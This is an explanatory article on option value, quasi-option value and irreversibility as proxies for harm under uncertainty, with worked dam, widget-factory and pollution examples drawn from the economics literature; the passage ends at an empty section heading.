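# Option value and irreversibility as proxies for harm in decisions under uncertainty

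## What it means to judge an action by whether it can be undone

Irreversibility and option value are ideas from decision theory about choices people must make before they know the relevant facts. *Irreversibility* is the degree to which an effect would remain if the decision-maker later tried to remove it. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open instead of settling it now. Economists, lawyers and philosophers often use the two ideas together, because someone who cannot tell whether an action is harmful can often tell whether it could be undone.

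For example, a river authority might own a valley with a good site for a dam. It can flood the valley this year, or leave it dry and decide again in ten years. Flooding can't be undone. The authority has a fair idea of what the water and power would sell for, but much less idea of what the dry valley is worth, since nobody has surveyed the plants or knows how many people will want to visit in thirty years. It would learn more about that by waiting the ten years.

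The standard method is to calculate the dam's *net present value*, which is the expected benefits minus the expected costs of building now instead of never, with later amounts discounted. The authority builds if the figure is positive. But this comparison leaves out the possibility of building later, for example in ten years. To see what that possibility is worth, Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares three ways of valuing the decision to leave the valley alone for now. A naive planner assumes that not building the dam today means never building it. A more careful planner knows that the dam can still be built later, but does not expect to learn anything in the meantime. A sophisticated planner expects to learn what the valley is worth and then decide.

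The careful planner puts a higher value on waiting than the naive one does, and the difference is the *simple option value*: the part of option value that remains without learning, or the worth of being able to act later instead of never. The sophisticated planner's value is higher again by the *quasi-option value*: the gain from deciding later with better information, given that one has waited. Neither amount can fall below zero, since a planner is free to ignore a choice or a piece of news. (Economists also use the bare words "option value" for something narrower. In the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, it is the gap between what a risk-averse person would pay in advance to secure a good and the benefit that person can expect from it.)

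The *irreversibility effect* is the claim that expecting better information later is a reason to take fewer irreversible steps now, so an authority awaiting a botanical survey should be slower to build than one that expects no survey. *Learning by acting* is learning that happens only if the authority takes the action, at least on a small scale. For example, building a low weir might show how the fish downstream will cope with a regulated river, which a survey cannot do.

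### How much of an effect would remain

Calling the flooding of a valley irreversible is a simplification. San Francisco began to consider the Hetch Hetchy Valley, in Yosemite, as a reservoir site as early as 1882, according to the National Park Service's *Hetch Hetchy*, and preservationists led by John Muir fought the plan. Congress approved the dam in 1913, and builders finished it in 1923. In 1987 Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, proposed studying its removal, according to EBSCO's *Hetch Hetchy Dam*. Naturalists then projected the stages in which a drained valley would recover for the Los Angeles Times' *Hetch Hetchy Restored*.

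A group that campaigns for draining the reservoir claims in *Restoration* that the river would return to its course at once and that grasses and sedges would come back within a few years. *The Revegetation of a Reservoir* is more guarded about what would grow there. It warns that replanting takes a great deal of labour and cannot guarantee a specific result, and that a lot depends on chance, such as whether passing birds drop acorns or weeds. So the flooding of Hetch Hetchy looks almost wholly reversible for the river's course and largely reversible for the grass. It is doubtful whether the old plant life can be restored, and the summers that people would have spent there since 1923 cannot be recovered.

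That last kind of loss comes with every act. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time runs in one direction. A couple who holiday in Greece one July cannot spend that July on anything else. Any act is irreversible by definition if it is described narrowly enough. A test that every act fails cannot help anyone choose between acts, and *Irreversible Loss* (2022), a handbook chapter on intergenerational ethics, discusses the resulting objection that the notion of irreversibility is empty.

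The objection is much weaker if we ask how much of an action's effect can be undone. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MichaelA (2023) asks roughly how much of our impact would remain if we moved something from one setting to another, came to regret it, and changed our behaviour accordingly. The answer is a quantity that we can't know for certain.

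*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay addressed to the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), defines reversibility in a way that could in principle be quantified. The reversibility of leaving state A for state B is the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to A. If return is impossible, the cost is infinite and reversibility is zero. For a developed park, the direct cost would include demolishing buildings and replanting trees, but not the tax revenue lost when businesses had to leave. The definition would likewise exclude the value of the water lost by restoring Hetch Hetchy. EBSCO reports that state and federal studies concluded the valley was worth more as a source of water than it would be restored. The dam might therefore count as fairly reversible even if that lost value means it is never removed.

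The essay uses the example of a white cloth, which anyone can dye black at any time but which takes far more work to make white again. This asymmetry matters more over long periods. If a social movement keeps getting chances to take a hard-to-reverse step, and the probability of taking it never drops below some floor above zero, the movement will almost certainly take the step if it lasts long enough. Defenders of a valley are in the same position because they have to defeat every proposal for a dam, and losing once is enough for the valley to be flooded. With a 1% chance of that each year, the probability that the valley is under water reaches 63% after a century and 95% after three. This result depends on the assumption of a floor, which might not hold if a law steadily hardened opinion against dams.

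Some effects fade by themselves, while others last until someone works to remove them. As an example of fading, MichaelA imagines a group that raises the profile of an issue among politicians, decides that this was a mistake, and stops, after which other business displaces it on the agenda. He expects active reversal to matter less than fading in most cases, but he was thinking of persuasion, where the attempts he could think of either seemed unlikely to achieve much or required misleading people. People have to remove a dam because concrete does not wash out on any useful timescale, though much of the regrowth afterwards happens unaided.

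Some effects can be compensated for but not undone. *Compensation* makes up for a loss, whereas *restoration* returns the earlier state. If air pollution kills 200 people, money may help their families but cannot bring back the dead. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1987 that money damages can seldom adequately remedy an environmental injury. Sunstein notes that the Court did not explain why, and suggests it is because some goods have no substitute. A species is not interchangeable with a sum of money just because people limit what they will pay to save it.

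The line between restoration and compensation is blurred in practice. After farmers clear a primary forest, a secondary forest may grow that looks similar but has different ecological features. The OECD gives this as an example of "gradations of irreversibility". The new forest restores the shade and view that some people valued, but may not bring back the particular species that mattered to others. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows for cases where repair is possible but inadequate, and for cases where outsiders can never know whether it was enough.

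Whether an action can be undone also depends on the timescale, which researchers often leave vague. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of the terms and found that 74.7% gave no explicit definition. They distinguish a relative sense (no return within the time that people care about) from a categorical one (no return at all, as with extinction). Even careful definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change compared natural recovery time with the time the system took to reach the disturbed state in the glossary of its fifth assessment report, but with the timescale of interest in the sixth. Damage that takes one year to do and twenty to heal is irreversible by the earlier definition, but reversible by the later one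 if the timescale of interest is a century. Both definitions count only natural recovery and leave out repair by people.

Finally, whether an action can be undone depends on the *baseline*, the state with which its result is compared. This could be, for example, the starting state or what would have happened without the action. Suppose that a neighbouring city would have flooded the valley ten years later anyway. The authority's dam has a permanent effect compared with the dry valley, but compared with what would have happened without it, the dam brought the flooding forward by ten years. MichaelA uses this second, counterfactual baseline, on which an effect can fade even though nothing visibly changes back. The climate studies that Buhr and colleagues collected include both kinds of baseline.

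### From lost choices to harm

A *proxy for harm* is a feature that is easier to observe than harm and that people use in its place when making decisions. Irreversibility can be used in this way.

1. We do not know what will prove valuable.
2. We can often see which choices an action removes. (Conditional.)
3. Mistakes that we can correct cost less than mistakes that we cannot. (Conditional.)
4. So the choices that an action removes can stand in for the harm it may do. (Conditional.)

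Only people in the predicament described in Step 1 need a proxy. They may be ignorant of more than facts. Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, argues that we do not know which conceptions of the good distant generations will choose to live by, so an irreversible loss may deprive them of options they would have valued more than we do.

Step 2 makes the whole approach attractive. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* describes reversibility as "easy to conceptualize and make snap judgements of". That is plausible for a dam, but the same essay concedes that it is very hard to assess how reversible it would be for a movement to abandon its norms of integrity. Social effects in general are probably closer to that case. Inaction also removes choices, and these losses are easy to overlook. Sunstein observes that if oil drilling is delayed by five years, the chance to have the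 oil during those years is permanently lost.

As for step 3, the ability to correct a mistake is useful only to people who will find out that they made one. The 2017 essay states that reversibility does not matter if we are already certain how valuable our strategies are or if we have no way of learning more. MichaelA adds that delay can be better than acting now only if we expect to decide with better information or expect the action to become more beneficial. While we wait, the benefits of acting usually shrink, and sometimes the opportunity disappears. He also mentions a middle course, which is to learn by running a pilot, a smaller or more easily reversed version of the action.

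Another argument for the proxy in the essay is that people usually have not tried the hard-to-reverse strategies they are considering, because if they had, they would already have made the choice. They therefore tend to know least where mistakes are hardest to correct. There are exceptions. Someone moving from a well-paid job into academia may find it hard to go back but can look at how other people's careers went, and a river authority can look at other people's reservoirs.

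Step 4 holds only if the lost choices were worth having. Filling in a local pond may be as irreversible as losing the Great Barrier Reef, yet we care more about the reef. Spiekermann concludes that nobody can say which irreversible losses matter without a worked-out view of what later generations will have reason to value. This is awkward because the proxy was supposed to make such a view unnecessary. Sunstein requires only that the change be for the worse and reach a certain size, but somebody still has to judge whether it meets both conditions.

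A proxy for harm can flag a harmless action (a *false alarm*) or pass a harmful one (a *miss*). Sunstein's example of losing a wisdom tooth illustrates a false alarm, because the loss is irreversible but doesn't call for special precautions. He also compares pollution that kills 200 people with pollution that makes 200 people ill. If all of the sick recover, the second case is a miss, because someone who considers only reversibility would allow the pollution.

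The familiar alternative to a proxy is an *enumerated list*, a rule that forbids only the actions or things it names. It also misses some harms. If the law protecting the valley forbids only mines, logging and hotels, it permits the dam.

### Where the idea grew up

The word came before the main result. Burton Weisbrod introduced "option value" in 1964 to capture the effect of uncertain demand for natural environments, according to the short history in Costello and Kolstad (2015), in *Mining and Quasi-Option Value*, and *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972) was already concerned with the irreversibility of many changes to the environment. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the ordinary net present value rule leaves out a value of waiting. Part of the impulse, Costello and Kolstad write, was a proposal to dam the Snake River in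 Idaho: the expected net benefits came out positive, and the prospect of losing a wild river for centuries seemed to make no difference to the analysis. (The example in Arrow and Fisher's paper was a redwood forest open to logging, by Sunstein's account.)

Investment theorists had been independently developing a related concept for firms deciding when to sink money into a project, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book brought it to a wide audience. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examined how the two concepts are related, and later work, which Traeger extends, established that they differ. Writers on humanity's long-run future then applied the reasoning to whole societies. They treat extinction as the extreme case and also discuss *lock-in*, in which a society's main features persist for a very long time whatever people later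 want. Researchers who study the side effects of artificial agents met the problem in another form, since a designer cannot list everything that an agent should leave alone. Some of them measure *reachability*, which is how surely or quickly the best available course of action leads from one state to another. A few years of building work would flood the dry valley, but in the simplified case no course of action would make it dry again.

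## How the value of waiting is calculated

Studies of pollution in the early 1970s tended to treat the damage as a known quantity. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how uncertainty about environmental costs should change a decision to develop. Henry's paper of the same year has the phrase "irreversibility effect" in its title. The simplest calculation of the value of waiting has two periods, and Traeger presents it in a notation that distinguishes naive, careful and sophisticated planners.

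In the first period the river authority chooses x₁. It either floods the valley (x₁ = 1) or leaves it dry (x₁ = 0). In the second period it chooses x₂. Flooding is irreversible, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1, whereas an authority that left the valley dry can still choose either. The model assumes that news about the valley's worth arrives between the two periods, whatever the authority did in the first. (If only building could reveal it, the case for building something would be stronger.)

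Let V(1) be the expected value of flooding now. This is the same for all three planners, because after flooding there is nothing left to decide. The value of leaving the valley dry differs between them:

- Vⁿ(0) is the naive planner's value (n for "never").
- Vᵖ(0) is the value for the careful planner, who can build later but learns nothing (p for "postpone").
- Vˡ(0) is the value for the sophisticated planner, who learns before choosing (l for "learn").

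All of these are present values. Net present value (NPV), simple option value (SOV) and quasi-option value (QOV) are the differences between them:

NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0)

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

An authority that expects to learn should build now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). If we subtract Vⁿ(0) from both sides, the left side becomes NPV. The right side becomes Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), which is the sum of QOV and SOV. So the rule is:

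Build now only if NPV > QOV + SOV.

A rule that counts the value of waiting can disagree with the ordinary rule only about projects with a positive NPV. The OECD manual stresses that learning changes the rule only when there is also uncertainty and irreversibility. For example, if the authority could undo the flooding at no cost, it would lose nothing by building first and learning later.

### Two examples

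In Traeger's first example, a project costs 1 and has an equal chance of paying 2 or nothing. Not doing the project is worth zero. A project that starts in the second period has the same cost and payoffs, but we multiply both by a discount factor β, which is below 1 because later amounts count for less.

Building now is worth −1 + ½ × 2 = 0, so NPV is zero. Building later without learning anything is also worth zero, so SOV is zero. If the authority learns first, it will build only in the good case, where it gains 2 − 1 = 1. This case has a one-half chance and the gain comes one period late, so QOV is ½β. Under the ordinary rule the authority would be indifferent between building now and never building, but once we count QOV, it should wait.

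Traeger also considers a case that lowers the good payoff to 1.5, which makes NPV −¼ and QOV ¼β. The ordinary rule correctly rules out building today. But an authority that sold the site because NPV was negative would give up an opportunity worth ¼β.

In the second example, the project pays 4 or nothing with equal probability, so NPV is −1 + ½ × 4 = 1. Building later without learning has the same expected gain one period late, so SOV is β. If the authority learns first, it builds only in the good case, gaining 3 with probability ½, which is worth 1.5β today. Subtracting SOV leaves a QOV of ½β. The authority should wait only if the sum of QOV and SOV, 1.5β, is greater than the NPV of 1, which requires β to be greater than 2/3.

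The same condition follows from comparing the loss from delay with the value of learning. Delay without learning reduces the value of the expected gain of 1 by 1 − β, because the gain arrives later. Learning is worth ½β, because there is an even chance that the news will keep the authority from wasting its outlay of 1. The authority should wait if the value of learning is larger than the loss from delay.

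A discount factor of 2/3 corresponds to an interest rate of 50% between the two periods. Hardly anyone discounts the future that heavily over a single year, so if the survey takes a year, the authority should wait. If the survey takes ten years, the same 50% is about 4.1% a year, and the authority should wait if it discounts at 3% a year but build at once if it discounts at 5%. Flooding is equally irreversible in all of these cases, so we can't decide whether to delay an action just from knowing that it can't be undone.

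The value of waiting also depends on how irreversible the decision is. If the authority in the second example could recover half of its outlay in the second period after bad news, a mistake would cost less, and waiting would be right only if β were above 0.8. Over ten years, that β corresponds to an annual discount rate of about 2.3%, so the authority that discounts at 3% should build immediately. If it could recover the whole outlay, it should never wait.

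Arrow and Fisher's argument allows for some irreversible actions. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, quote them as writing that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which we then weigh against costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann were replying to the economist A. M. Freeman, who had disputed that QOV is always positive. They argue that he had confused QOV with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. In the second example with β at 0.6, QOV is 0.3, but waiting is 0.1 worse than building now.

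They describe QOV as a shadow tax on development, the charge that would lead an authority to the right decision if it otherwise ignored the prospect of learning. But they agree with Freeman that nobody can estimate this charge separately, since calculating it requires a full analysis of the decision. QOV is therefore of limited help to someone who cannot tell what an action will do. That person can be sure that QOV is not negative, but can't know how large it is without putting values on the possible outcomes.

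*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) calculates quasi-option value (QOV) for a partly hypothetical case. A wild relative of corn grows in a remote, mountainous part of the Mexican state of Jalisco, and breeders might use it to create a perennial crop. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25% chance that preserving the area brings any future benefit and a 90% chance that developing it does. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, but QOV is still $0.328 billion. Developing now is therefore right only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. The figure depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. Fisher and Hanemann also admit to "cheating", because botanists had already discovered the plant.

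### Why good news does not count

Someone deciding whether to wait does not need to know everything about what might happen. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, which he published in revised form in 1983, considers an investor who can commit to a project this period or put off the decision. News arrives each period, but delay makes the project more expensive. The investor should commit only if

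cost of delay > probability that the next news will reveal a mistake × expected size of that mistake.

Good news does not appear in this condition, because an investor who commits today and then hears good news has nothing to regret. This is the "bad news principle", a name Maoz credits to Bernanke in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*.

Changing the payoffs in Traeger's second example illustrates the principle. If the good payoff rises from 4 to 10, NPV rises from 1 to 4, but QOV stays at ½β. The authority would have built the dam anyway, so learning that the payoff is good would not change its plans. If the good payoff stays at 4 and the bad one falls from 0 to −1 (perhaps because the reservoir spreads disease), QOV doubles to β, because the authority can now avoid a loss of 2 by learning the bad news before it builds.

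Bernanke holds the cost of delay fixed, but in Traeger's model it rises with the good payoff. With a payoff of 10, the authority should wait only if β is greater than 8/9. Bernanke's principle is also limited to projects that look worth doing now. When NPV is negative, as in the example with a payoff of 1.5, the authority would not build now, so only good news could change its decision.

The size of a project's net present value (NPV) is a poor guide to whether we should wait. Bernanke points out that it can be right to start a project with a small positive NPV immediately and to defer another with an arbitrarily large NPV.

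His main illustration is an economy that imports energy, just after the exporters have formed a cartel that may or may not last. Investors can turn their resources into energy-using machines, which do best if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which do best if it survives. They cannot convert one kind into the other. Investors may do better to wait, even though both kinds are sure to earn something and idle resources earn nothing.

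But suppose the cartel has an even chance of surviving each period and the discount factor is 0.9. Investors who care only about average returns will build nothing if two conditions hold. Energy-using machines must earn less than about 82% of what energy-saving ones earn while the cartel lasts, and energy-saving machines must earn less than about 82% of what energy-using ones would earn without it. Bernanke adds that multiplying the lowest of the three returns by ten, the middle one by a hundred and the highest by a thousand would probably stop investment, even though every machine had become far more productive. Neither machine does any harm in this example. An investor who commits risks missing the better of two good options, so a high value of waiting does not by itself indicate that an action is dangerous.

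### No dislike of risk

None of these results assumes risk aversion, which is a willingness to accept a lower average result in return for less uncertainty. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 proof that QOV is never negative does not depend on attitudes to risk. Vˡ(0) contains the average value from making the best choice in each case, while Vᵖ(0) contains the highest average value that a single choice can give across all cases. By Jensen's inequality, the first average is at least as large as the second. In Traeger's second example, they are 1.5 and 1 before discounting. Bernanke notes that his result holds even for investors who enjoy risk.

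Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) makes the same point with an imaginary widget factory. The factory costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50 with equal probability and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today, so the firm should wait.

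Suppose the firm could eliminate the risk by selling widgets in advance at next year's expected price of $100. Building now would then give it a certain $300, which is still less than the $386 from waiting. Hedging protects the firm from price changes, but it doesn't recover the money spent on a factory that turned out not to be worth building. Building now would be the right choice only if the factory cost less than $642, even though its NPV is positive at any cost below $1,100.

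### Two option values with similar names

The $86 difference between waiting and building now is an example of the option value that Dixit and Pindyck define in their 1994 book. In Traeger's notation it is

DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}.

The first term is the highest value the planner can achieve when able to build now, later or never, and to learn before building later. The second is the highest value the planner can achieve when the choice is now or never. The Dixit–Pindyck option value (DPOV) is therefore the net gain from being able to postpone the decision and learn. QOV is the gain from learning alone, for a planner who will wait anyway.

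| Project | β | NPV | SOV | QOV | DPOV | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 2 or 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Wait |
| Pays 4 or 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Wait |
| Pays 4 or 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | Build now |

DPOV and QOV are equal for the first project, where NPV and SOV are both zero. For the second project at β = 0.9, DPOV is 0.1 lower than QOV, which is the cost of delay. At β = 0.6, DPOV is zero because the authority would not use its right to wait. The decision rule is to postpone if DPOV is positive and otherwise apply the ordinary NPV rule. Traeger thinks this makes DPOV the more straightforward guide to action, whereas QOV and SOV better show the trade-off between learning and delay.

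Economists confused the two values for some years. Fisher argued in 1997 that they were equivalent, which would have let environmental economists use the much larger body of results about financial options. Both values compare the best choice after learning with the best choice before it. But Fisher's derivation allows the planner who does not learn to build later, while in Dixit and Pindyck's comparison that planner must build now or never. Fisher also cancels terms that cancel only if waiting is the best choice both with and without learning. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that his argument relied partly on a faulty inequality, and Fisher conceded that the values are equal only in special cases.

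Dixit and Pindyck's book has a version of the widget factory with the prices and the cost doubled. For that version, the 2015 paper gives a DPOV of $173 and a QOV of $227. The difference, about $55, is what a firm would lose by waiting a year and learning nothing.

DPOV can also be larger than QOV. Suppose the authority knows for certain that a dam built today would lose 1, but that growing demand for water will make a dam built in ten years worth 1 in today's terms. There is nothing to learn, so QOV is zero. DPOV is 1, all of it from better timing. So a high DPOV doesn't necessarily mean that we are very uncertain.

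QOV also differs from the ordinary value of information, which is how much knowing the facts would improve the best result available to the decision-maker. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two are distinct and that QOV is always at least as large as the value of information.

For the project that pays 4 or nothing, with β at 0.9, an authority that expects to learn nothing builds now and gets 1, while one that expects to learn waits and gets 1.35. The information is therefore worth 0.35, but QOV is 0.45. With β at 0.6, both authorities build now and the information is worth nothing, but QOV is still 0.3. QOV is larger because it is calculated as if the authority will wait, even where waiting is a mistake, so a positive QOV doesn't show that a survey is worth paying for.

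The 2015 paper claims that Hanemann was wrong about the lower bound, but it equates the value of information with DPOV. In the example of growing demand for water, DPOV exceeds QOV, but the value of information is zero because there is nothing to find out. The bound holds under the definition in Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper.

These results apply to a choice between full development and none. There, the irreversibility effect follows directly, because the prospect of learning raises the value of waiting and doesn't change the value of building now. Hanemann warns that some of his conclusions need modifying when the authority can develop any part of the valley, and in some models better information weakens the case for caution.

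### When news keeps arriving

In the two-period model, all the news arrives at once, but the value of most real projects keeps changing, so there is always more to learn. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) introduces this problem with the example of a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would damage the ecology beyond repair, whereas a government that defers can still build later. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a margin, which the paper calculates.

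In Pindyck's presentation of their model, a firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time in return for a project worth V. It can't get the money back. The value of the project changes according to

dV = αV dt + σV dz.

Here dV is the change in V over a very short time dt, α is the expected growth rate, and dz is a random shock that averages zero. The volatility σ measures how large the random changes are. At σ = 0.2, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes is about 20%. The firm always knows the project's current value, but its future value is uncertain.

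The calculation also uses the risk-free interest rate, r, and the payout rate, δ. The payout rate is the total return investors require from owning the project minus the growth rate α, and it measures the cost of delay. For an apartment building, this cost would be the rent an investor misses by holding a right to buy the building instead of owning it. If δ were zero, waiting would cost nothing and the firm would never invest. If δ is very large, the firm must effectively invest immediately or not at all, so the ordinary NPV rule applies.

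Let F(V) be the value of the right to invest. Until the firm uses this right, its value has to satisfy

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0,

where F′ is the slope of F and F″ is the rate at which the slope changes. This equation makes a risk-free combination of the right to invest and a bet against the project earn the risk-free rate. If V falls to zero it stays there, so F(0) = 0. The solution is F = aVᵇ, where a is a constant and

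b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

The firm invests when V reaches a threshold V*. At that point the right to invest must be worth exactly what the firm gets by using it, so F(V*) = V* − I. The two values must also have the same slope there, so F′(V*) = 1. Otherwise the firm could do better by moving the threshold. Solving these two conditions gives

V* = bI/(b − 1).

In the standard textbook case, r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%. Because r − δ is zero, b = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, and the threshold is 2I. A project that costs $1 million must therefore be worth $2 million before the firm should commit, because the firm pays $1 million in cash and also gives up a right to invest that is worth another $1 million. The published version of *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) likewise reports that, for reasonable parameter values, it is best to wait until benefits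 are twice the costs.

The threshold depends on σ and δ, so it is not always twice the cost. If we raise σ to 30%, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost. Greater volatility makes the right to invest more valuable, but it also makes the firm slower to use that right. If we instead leave σ at 20% and raise δ to 8%, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the cost.

The same formula can show a higher interest rate r raising or lowering the threshold, depending on what else we hold constant. Pindyck keeps the payout rate fixed and finds that a higher r raises the threshold, because it mainly reduces the present value of a cost that the firm will pay later. McDonald and Siegel keep the growth rate fixed and find that a higher r lowers the threshold, because it makes delay more costly.

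McDonald and Siegel also allow for opportunities that get worse or disappear. With an interest rate of 2%, σ² at 0.02 and no expected growth, the right to invest in a project with an NPV of zero is worth 25 cents for each dollar of the project's cost. If the benefits instead shrink by 5% a year on average, the right is still worth 6.3 cents. In their model, a higher chance that the benefits will suddenly vanish reduces the margin the firm should demand before investing, just as a higher interest rate does.

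Pindyck's results, like those of the two-period models, don't depend on risk aversion. They do assume that there are traded assets whose prices move with the project's value, so that the market sets the price of its risk. Without such assets, the planner can still calculate a threshold but has to choose a discount rate. Pindyck says that no theory determines the correct rate without restrictive assumptions about preferences. McDonald and Siegel add that investors' risk aversion can reverse the effects of volatility and the interest rate on the threshold. So waiting can be valuable even without risk aversion, but attitudes to risk may still affect how long we should wait.

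*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* reports that uncertainty reduced investment among a panel of US manufacturing firms, which fits models of irreversible investment. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but doesn't show that firms calculate thresholds or wait for the right amount of time. A river authority would find the calculation much harder than a manufacturer would, because no market price tracks the value of a wild valley. It would have to guess σ, and a dam worth two and a half times its cost should go ahead if the guess is 20% but not if it is 30%.

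## When expecting to learn more does not justify more caution

The irreversibility effect follows directly when a river authority must flood the whole valley or none of it, but most decisions allow something in between, such as flooding part of a valley or emitting somewhat less carbon dioxide. Today's choice may also do damage later even if it leaves every later choice open. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out what has to be true for the effect to hold in such cases. Where his condition fails, people who expect to learn more may have reason to take a larger irreversible step now.

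### Better information and Epstein's condition

To isolate the effect of learning, we compare two planners who start with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they expect. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that a rare plant grows in the valley. One expects a desk study that would move that probability to 60% or 40%, and the other expects a field survey that would move it to 90% or 10%. The two results of each study are equally likely, so the average is 50% in both cases. The field survey is more informative because it would move the probability further from 50%. Perfect information would move it to 100% or 0%.

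In symbols, let qⱼ be the probability of receiving message j and πⱼ the beliefs that the planner would hold after receiving it. A source of news with these values is better than another, with values qⱼ′ and πⱼ′, if

Σ qⱼρ(πⱼ) ≥ Σ qⱼ′ρ(πⱼ′) for every convex function ρ.

(A convex function curves upwards, so its average rises when we spread out its inputs.) Epstein takes this definition from the statistician David Blackwell. It is equivalent to saying that every decision-maker would do at least as well with the first source as with the second.

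Now let x₁ be the size of the step that the planner takes today, x₂ the later choice, and ξ the beliefs held when making the later choice. The best value the planner can then achieve is

J(x₁, ξ) = max Σ ξᵢU(x₁, x₂, zᵢ),

where the planner picks the best x₂ still available, zᵢ are the possible facts and U is the planner's utility. Let J₁ be the change in J from a slightly larger step today. Provided that J is concave in x₁ (it curves downwards), Epstein's theorem says:

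- If J₁ is concave in ξ, better information never makes the best step today larger.
- If J₁ is convex in ξ, better information never makes it smaller.
- If J₁ is neither, the answer depends on the particular news.

The planner should hold back if spreading out their later beliefs lowers the average value of going slightly further today.

In Epstein's example of a case where the effect holds, a planner can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. For the last acre paved today, let m be the expected later value of having it paved instead of farmed. If m turns out positive, the planner would have paved the acre later anyway, so paving it early makes no difference to the later period. If m turns out negative, the planner cannot avoid the loss. The later consequence of paving today is therefore the smaller of 0 and m, which is a concave function of beliefs.

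Suppose that m is −10 on present knowledge, and that a survey would move it to +10 or −30 with equal probability. Paving the acre today has an expected later cost of 10 without the survey. If the survey is coming, the later cost will be either 0 or 30, so the expected cost rises to 15. An acre that brings an immediate benefit of 12 is therefore worth paving today only if no survey is coming. But a survey that would move m only to −5 or −15 leaves the expected later cost at 10, because the planner would regret the highway in either case.

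*Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler 2002) confirms the effect for this kind of problem, but finds that its direction becomes ambiguous when the planner can restore the land at a cost. If restoring the acre costs 10, the later cost of paving it can never exceed 10. The survey that moves m to +10 or −30 now reduces the expected later cost from 10 to 5, so the planner should pave more before the survey. If m had started at 0 and the survey would move it to +10 or −10, the expected later cost would rise from 0 to 5, and the planner should pave less. Most real effects can be partly undone at some cost, so this ambiguity seriously limits the irreversibility effect.

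### A good that may turn out to be toxic

In the farmland example, today's decision affects the later period only by narrowing the choices available then. *Option Value and Flexibility* points out that Arrow, Fisher and Henry all relied on this assumption. The assumption does not fit pollution, because carbon dioxide released today adds to later damage whether or not later choices are limited.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a good that people consume in two periods and that may prove toxic in the second. Their examples include asbestos, radon and greenhouse gases. Consumption is c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and a fraction δ of the first period's consumption remains toxic. Total exposure is therefore C = δc₁ + c₂. Each unit of exposure does damage x, which nobody knows at the start. Scientists report on x between the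 periods, and society then chooses c₂. It maximises

u(c₁) + the expected value of v(c₂ − xC),

where u and v measure the utility of consumption in each period.

Better science has two opposing effects on c₁, the amount of the good society uses in the first period. Society can expect to be better off in the second period, because it will be able to use more of the good if it looks safe and less if it looks dangerous. This makes present use less worrying, which Gollier and colleagues call a wealth effect. But because society will respond to what it learns, its exposure will also vary more, and it may end up heavily exposed to something that proves harmful after all. This is a reason to use less today, which they call the precautionary effect.

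Which effect is larger depends on two properties of v. *Absolute risk aversion*, A = −v″/v′, measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as consumption rises. *Absolute prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly people want to save when their future becomes riskier. If we set aside any limit on how far society can cut exposure later, better information reduces present use only if

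P ≥ 2A.

For small risks we can see where the factor of two comes from. Let m now be the expected net benefit of a unit of exposure (1 − x on average) and s² its variance. Society's best exposure is then about m/(As²). Compared with having no exposure, this raises expected consumption by m²/(As²), which lowers the value of an extra unit by a proportion A × m²/(As²) = m²/s². It also creates a variance of m²/(A²s²), which raises the value of an extra unit by a proportion ½PA × m²/(A²s²) = (P/2A) × m²/s². The net change is

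(P/2A − 1) × m²/s².

Better information spreads out m and so increases the average of m²/s². If P is greater than 2A, this increase makes an extra unit of later consumption more valuable. Present use reduces later consumption, so society should use less now. If P is less than 2A, society should use more now.

The condition is sufficient for small risks, for risks with only two possible levels of damage, and for a family of utility functions in which 1/A changes linearly with wealth. Gollier and colleagues prove that for any utility function outside that family, better information reduces present use in some circumstances and increases it in others, so attitudes to risk alone cannot determine its effect.

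### Checking the condition against ordinary attitudes to risk

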